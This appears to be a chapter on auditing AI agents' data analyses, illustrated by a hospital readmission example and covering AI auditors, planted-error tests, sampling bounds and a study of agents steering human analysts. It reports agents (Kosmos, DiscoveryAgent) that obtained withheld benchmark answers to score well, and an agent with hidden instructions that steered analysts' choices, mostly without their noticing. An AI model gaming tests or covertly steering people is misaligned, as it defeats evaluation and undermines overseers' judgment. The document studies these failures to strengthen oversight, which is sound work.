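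The m-value also depends on how often the agents try each kind of analysis. If they fit another 1,000 minor variations on the regression with age and sex, and all of these give less than 6.5 points, the hospital's m-value falls from 0.024 to 0.012, although the auditor has learned almost nothing new. Duplicates are common. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 35% of Claude Code's models matched another of its models on every recorded choice.

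Miao, Pritchard and Zou acknowledge that the result depends on the harness, the beliefs and the prompts, and that another set of runs might give a different number. They recommend fixing and reporting the whole procedure, and warn that model updates will limit exact replication. If analyses that estimate different things are pooled, a reported result can also look unusual just because it estimates something different from the others. The hospital should therefore fix its estimand before collecting alternative analyses.

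To test how much the choice of agent matters, Miao, Pritchard and Zou rebuilt the set of analyses with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The two sets gave very similar rankings of the human regressions, with a correlation of 0.93, and the m-value fell on the same side of 0.05 in both sets for 93% of the regressions. The 93% is less impressive because calling every regression typical would have matched the original set 86.5% of the time. Both models may also share blind spots, as Bertran and colleagues caution about language models in general, so their agreement doesn't show that the typical analysis is correct.

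A small m-value is most useful as a reason to check what the unusual analyses have in common. The hospital's auditor might find that all 12 analyses with estimates of 6.5 points or more drop untreated patients who had no kidney test, which would reveal a mistake. But if those 12 were the only ones to adjust for how ill the patients were at discharge, the auditor would have good reason to trust them over the other 988.

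## Dividing the review between people and AI auditors

A full audit involves dozens of checks, from hashing the input files to judging whether 30 days is a sensible limit for starting the drug. If an agent produces fifty analyses in a month, the hospital's staff can't do every check themselves. Ordinary programs can do some of the checks, and so can an *AI auditor*, a language-model agent that examines another agent's record.

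### Which checks to give to whom

A program should do any check that can be computed from the files, because it gives the same answer every time and can run on every analysis. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on digital experiments, suggests turning standard calculations and filters into fixed routines for agents to use. Harder choices, such as trade-offs between measures, may need explicit agreement within the organization. Two agents can analyze the same experiment over different periods and both be correct, so someone has to choose the period that suits the decision at hand.

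An AI auditor is most useful for tasks that require a lot of reading but produce results a person can verify quickly. For each problem it raises, it should cite the log entry or line of code so that a reviewer can check the evidence directly.

| Part of the audit | A program can settle | An AI auditor can propose | A person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Whether the saved code returns the reported number | Which log entries support each sentence of the report | Whether the report answers the hospital's question |
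| Cohort | Whether the counts in the flow table add up | Diagnosis codes that the agent may have missed | When follow-up should start |
| Joins | Whether any patients repeat or disappear | Columns that the agent may have confused | What a row in an undocumented table stands for |
| Model | Whether the formula matches the plan | Variables that the drug could have affected | Whether the model lacks an important cause of readmission |
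| Selection | How many models the log contains | Points where the agent changed course after seeing an estimate | Which alternative analyses are reasonable |

The last column is for people who know the data and the purpose of the analysis. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for long research projects. An economist who used it to study home insurance in Florida wanted a description of what homeowners pay. The agent drifted towards claims about causes, and the economist had to correct it repeatedly between rounds.

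Some evidence supports dividing the work instead of having a person and an AI do all of it together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments covered many kinds of task, so it is only a weak guide to auditing.

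### Starting with the choices that matter most

People should first review the choices that could change the hospital's decision. To find them, the auditor reruns the analysis with every reasonable alternative to each choice, changing one choice at a time, and notes the largest change in the estimate for each. The auditor then compares that change with the gap between the reported estimate and the value at which the hospital would decide differently.

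Suppose the hospital would stop prescribing drug A if it raised readmissions by 2 points or more, and the agent reports an increase of 2.3 points. Any choice that could move the estimate by more than 0.3 points could change the decision. The first five rows below show how far each error in the earlier examples moved the estimate from the true value of zero. The last row shows an invented minor choice.

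| Choice | Possible change in the estimate | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Counting readmissions from discharge or from day 30 | 13.3 points | 1 |
| Adjusting for leg swelling on day 30 | 5.3 points | 2 |
| Dropping patients without a kidney test | 2.8 points | 3 |
| Keeping repeated rows for patients with several fills | 2.7 points | 4 |
| Keeping patients who died in hospital | 2.3 points | 5 |
| Entering age in years or in ten-year bands | 0.2 points | Sample |

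When missing data prevent the auditor from rerunning the alternative, they can still work out the worst case. Suppose the agent dropped 50 untreated patients whose outcomes it couldn't read, and 125 of the remaining 500 (25%) returned. The untreated rate would be 22.7% (125/550) if none of the 50 returned and 31.8% (175/550) if all of them did. Dropping them could therefore move the estimate by up to 6.8 percentage points, so someone should try to recover the records.

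Changing one thing at a time also exposes errors that cancel out. Together, the two faulty joins in the earlier example moved the estimate by only 0.1 points, but correcting either one alone moves it by almost 3 points. Several minor choices can add up, so the auditor should also try changing them together.

The ranking shouldn't use only the estimate. Grouping patients by hospital can leave the estimate unchanged but raise the p-value from 0.016 to 0.086. If the hospital's decision depends on statistical significance, the choice of whether to group patients should rank near the top.

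An AI auditor can list alternative analyses and run them, but it may miss the one that matters. A person should write the protocol of the ideal trial first, then compare it with the AI auditor's list. They should also make each choice based on the reasons for it, because picking the version with the estimate they like best would repeat the problem the audit is meant to catch.

### What a clean sample can show

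The fifty analyses might contain 2,000 minor choices, too many for anyone to read. The hospital can check a random sample instead. Suppose a reviewer examines *n* choices and finds no errors. If a share *e* of all the choices are wrong and the reviewer catches a share *s* of the errors they see, the probability of this clean result is

(1 − *s*·*e*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%. It is approximately

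*e* = 3 / (*n*·*s*).

For a sample of 60 choices and a reviewer who catches every error, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 10%, so as many as 200 of the 2,000 choices could be wrong even when the reviewer finds no errors in the sample.

| Choices checked, no errors found | Reviewer catches all errors | Catches half | Catches a quarter |
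|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 19% | 38% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

If the perfect reviewer finds one error in the 60, the bound rises from 5% to about 8%.

The hospital can estimate *s*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, by planting known errors in copies of old analyses. If it plants 20 and the reviewer finds 10, the best estimate of *s* is 0.5, but with so few errors the true value could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73. If *s* is 0.27, finding no errors in a sample of 60 would only show that the error rate is below about 18%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a reviewer may easily spot a wrong total and still miss a wrong start date.

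Random sampling is unsuitable for the most important choices. If one choice in 1,000 would reverse the result, a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. Any sample also has to be random, ideally drawn from all fifty analyses. If all 60 choices come from two runs, one misunderstanding by the agent could affect dozens of them or none.

### How well AI auditors find errors

Queen and colleagues tested an AI auditor on errors they had planted. They took 50 claims from a project in which DiscoveryAgent built a model to classify variable stars, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The auditor had to find the altered claims and cite evidence from the project's records. They repeated the test with five different selections of claims to alter. They also ran it on the records of an ordinary coding agent and of Kosmos, another automated research system.

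They scored the auditor with F1, the accuracy measure from 0 to 1 used earlier for code-checking models. If *T* is the number of errors found, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of errors missed,

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*).

With GPT-5.6-Sol as the auditor, the average F1 score on DiscoveryAgent's records was 0.965. F1 doesn't separate false alarms from misses, but a score this high allows at most about two mistakes in total per 50 claims. Even if they were all false alarms, the auditor would have wrongly flagged about 7% of the correct claims.

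In a report with only one false claim among 50, that rate would produce three or four false alarms for every real error.

When the auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the reports alone were almost useless for finding these errors.

The organization of the records mattered too. The auditors did worse on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, even though these contained the necessary evidence. One altered claim about Kosmos's work said that 58.7% of stars had data in a certain colour band, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary in Kosmos's records didn't give the true figure and instead pointed to another file that did. For the coding agent, the researchers removed a warning that the same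 data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the omission. Auditors can check an altered number against the record, but to catch a missing warning they have to realize that there should have been one.

#### People with an AI auditor

The same researchers tested whether an AI auditor helps people review a paper. They generated a paper about a DiscoveryAgent project on protein mutations and inserted errors that contradicted the code or logs. Eight people had up to an hour to review it. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the saved records and an AI auditor to question.

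| | Paper and code | With records and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but with four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer could account for much of it. The second group also had records that the first group lacked, so it is unclear how much the AI auditor contributed. Some of the other 19 problems that the second group reported may be real mistakes that nobody inserted, rather than false alarms.

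People sometimes corrected the AI auditor. In one case, it flagged two numbers in the paper as inconsistent, and the participant pointed to a figure that supported both. The auditor then withdrew the objection because the numbers measured different things.

#### Hints from other reviewers

An AI auditor should form its verdict before it learns what anyone else thinks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether another agent has completed its task. The researchers added to the judge's instructions a remark that contradicted its original verdict. In the mild version, the remark came from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. This turned 4% to 15% of correct verdicts into wrong ones, depending on the dataset. The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14% for Qwen3-235B.

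A hospital analyst who suspects that the cohort is wrong should ask the AI auditor to check it without mentioning the suspicion, which could influence the auditor's judgment. The agent's assurance that it checked everything could have a similar influence, so the auditor should see the code and row counts before that assurance.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Two AI systems can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. Suppose an analysis contains 100 errors, and each of two AI auditors catches 80 of them. If their misses are independent, the second catches 16 of the 20 errors that the first missed, leaving four. If they tend to miss the same kinds of errors, they might both miss 15. Each still catches 80, but together they let through almost four times as many errors.

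| | Independent misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 64 | 75 |
| Only one catches | 32 | 10 |
| Both miss | 4 | 15 |
| Agreement | 68% | 90% |

The pair with shared blind spots agrees more often and misses more errors.

Models can miss the same errors because their developers train them on much of the same text. For example, if published analyses often start follow-up at discharge, two models may both treat this as normal. Using models from different companies probably helps, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such models may still make similar errors.

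Their own project shows how little a high agreement rate can establish. AutoAnalysis updates itself, with GPT models that screen abstracts, review full papers and extract results. An audit agent that runs on Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage:

| Stage | Agreement | 95% interval | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 27 of 30 (90%) | 74–97% | Borderline cases |
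| Reviewing full papers | 25 of 30 (83%) | 66–93% | The audit agent couldn't open the full text |
| Extracting results | No incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers | Up to 10% of papers could contain an error | None |

The sample sizes make the intervals wide. The agreement rates also look less impressive because the pipeline rejects most papers. It rejected 84% of the 15,495 abstracts it screened, then 83% of the papers it reviewed in full. An audit agent that rejected every paper without reading it would be expected to agree about as often, 84% of the time on abstracts and 83% on full papers. The five disagreements over full papers aren't evidence of pipeline mistakes, because the audit agent couldn't read those papers.

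The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check because the sample was small and they weren't independent raters. They acknowledge that agreement with the audit agent doesn't establish accuracy and that larger independent audits are needed. For the hospital's audits, planted errors would be a better test than a second AI review, because the hospital knows the right answers.

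### Asking the same questions of every log

When a hospital has fifty logs, an auditor can look for patterns that don't show up in any single report. In a *systematic log analysis*, the auditor writes a fixed list of questions before reading the logs and answers every question for every run. The questions might include whether the agent saw an estimate before it finalized the cohort and whether it opened any file it wasn't supposed to use. A program can check times and file names, and an AI auditor can label the rest. A person then checks a random sample of the labels, including some from runs that the AI auditor considered clean, because any problems it missed will be in those runs.

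*ForkSCOPE* (2026) argues for examining individual choices across many runs instead of passing or failing whole reports. Whole-report review can miss selective analysis, since it passed many of the reports by agents with opposed beliefs in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. For example, an auditor who compares the start date each run used to count readmissions may find that 40 of the 50 analyses wrongly count from discharge. They can then correct all 40 together instead of finding the mistake one report at a time.

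Auditors can also use logs to check whether a high score came from good prediction or from access to the test answers, which they can't tell from the score alone. In the protein project, the agents had to predict the effects of mutations whose measured values were withheld for testing. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. DiscoveryAgent had also downloaded withheld data. Its audit agent traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers then restored the state saved after round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and repeated the later rounds.

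### Reviewers who worked with the agent

If the hospital asks the analyst who supervised the agent to review its work, the reviewer will already know the data but may have absorbed the agent's preferences during the analysis. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomized experiment (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to evaluate an advice programme for the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend whether to expand it.

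The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each of these four choices had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

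The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Agreement ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to the Obozrevatel news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Among analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

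The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36% when it didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.069). But the four choices had already shaped the estimate on which the analysts based their recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 61%.

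The analysts often didn't report this influence. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, 52% of those who completed the final survey considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced this group about as much as it had the other analysts.

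Both options in this experiment were always defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The researchers made the agent's preferences unusually strong to measure the effect, and they tested only one task. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that they registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, although an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that.

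People can also be persuaded by bad advice from an AI. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by other researchers, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Expertise may not be enough to prevent such errors. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

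#### Speed and errors

Working with an agent may still be worthwhile. Besides the 50 analysts with an agent, 11 others did the same task without one:

| | With an agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Made a serious error of method | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |

Mediafax reports that the 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average. The coin flips determined what the agent favoured, not who used one, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the agent. Less experienced analysts would probably have been slower and made more mistakes anyway.

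#### What the hospital can do

A log entry showing that the supervising analyst approved a choice is therefore weak evidence that they checked it independently, even if they give a good reason. Their saying that they made up their own mind doesn't prove it, because the participants who felt this way were influenced too.

The researchers suggest asking for the expert's view before the agent recommends anything, having the agent argue for both options, and deciding in advance which choices people must make themselves. Judging by the 60% figure, asking for the expert's view first may not keep the analyst from switching, but it leaves a record. If the log shows that the analyst first wanted to start follow-up at day 30 and switched to discharge after the agent objected, a reviewer knows which choice to examine.

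For the few choices at the top of the ranking, the hospital should also ask someone who hasn't seen the agent's arguments. It could give a cardiologist the question, a description of the tables and the two possible start dates, and ask for a written choice with a reason. If the cardiologist used the same model to think it through, their agreement with the analyst would again be weak evidence.
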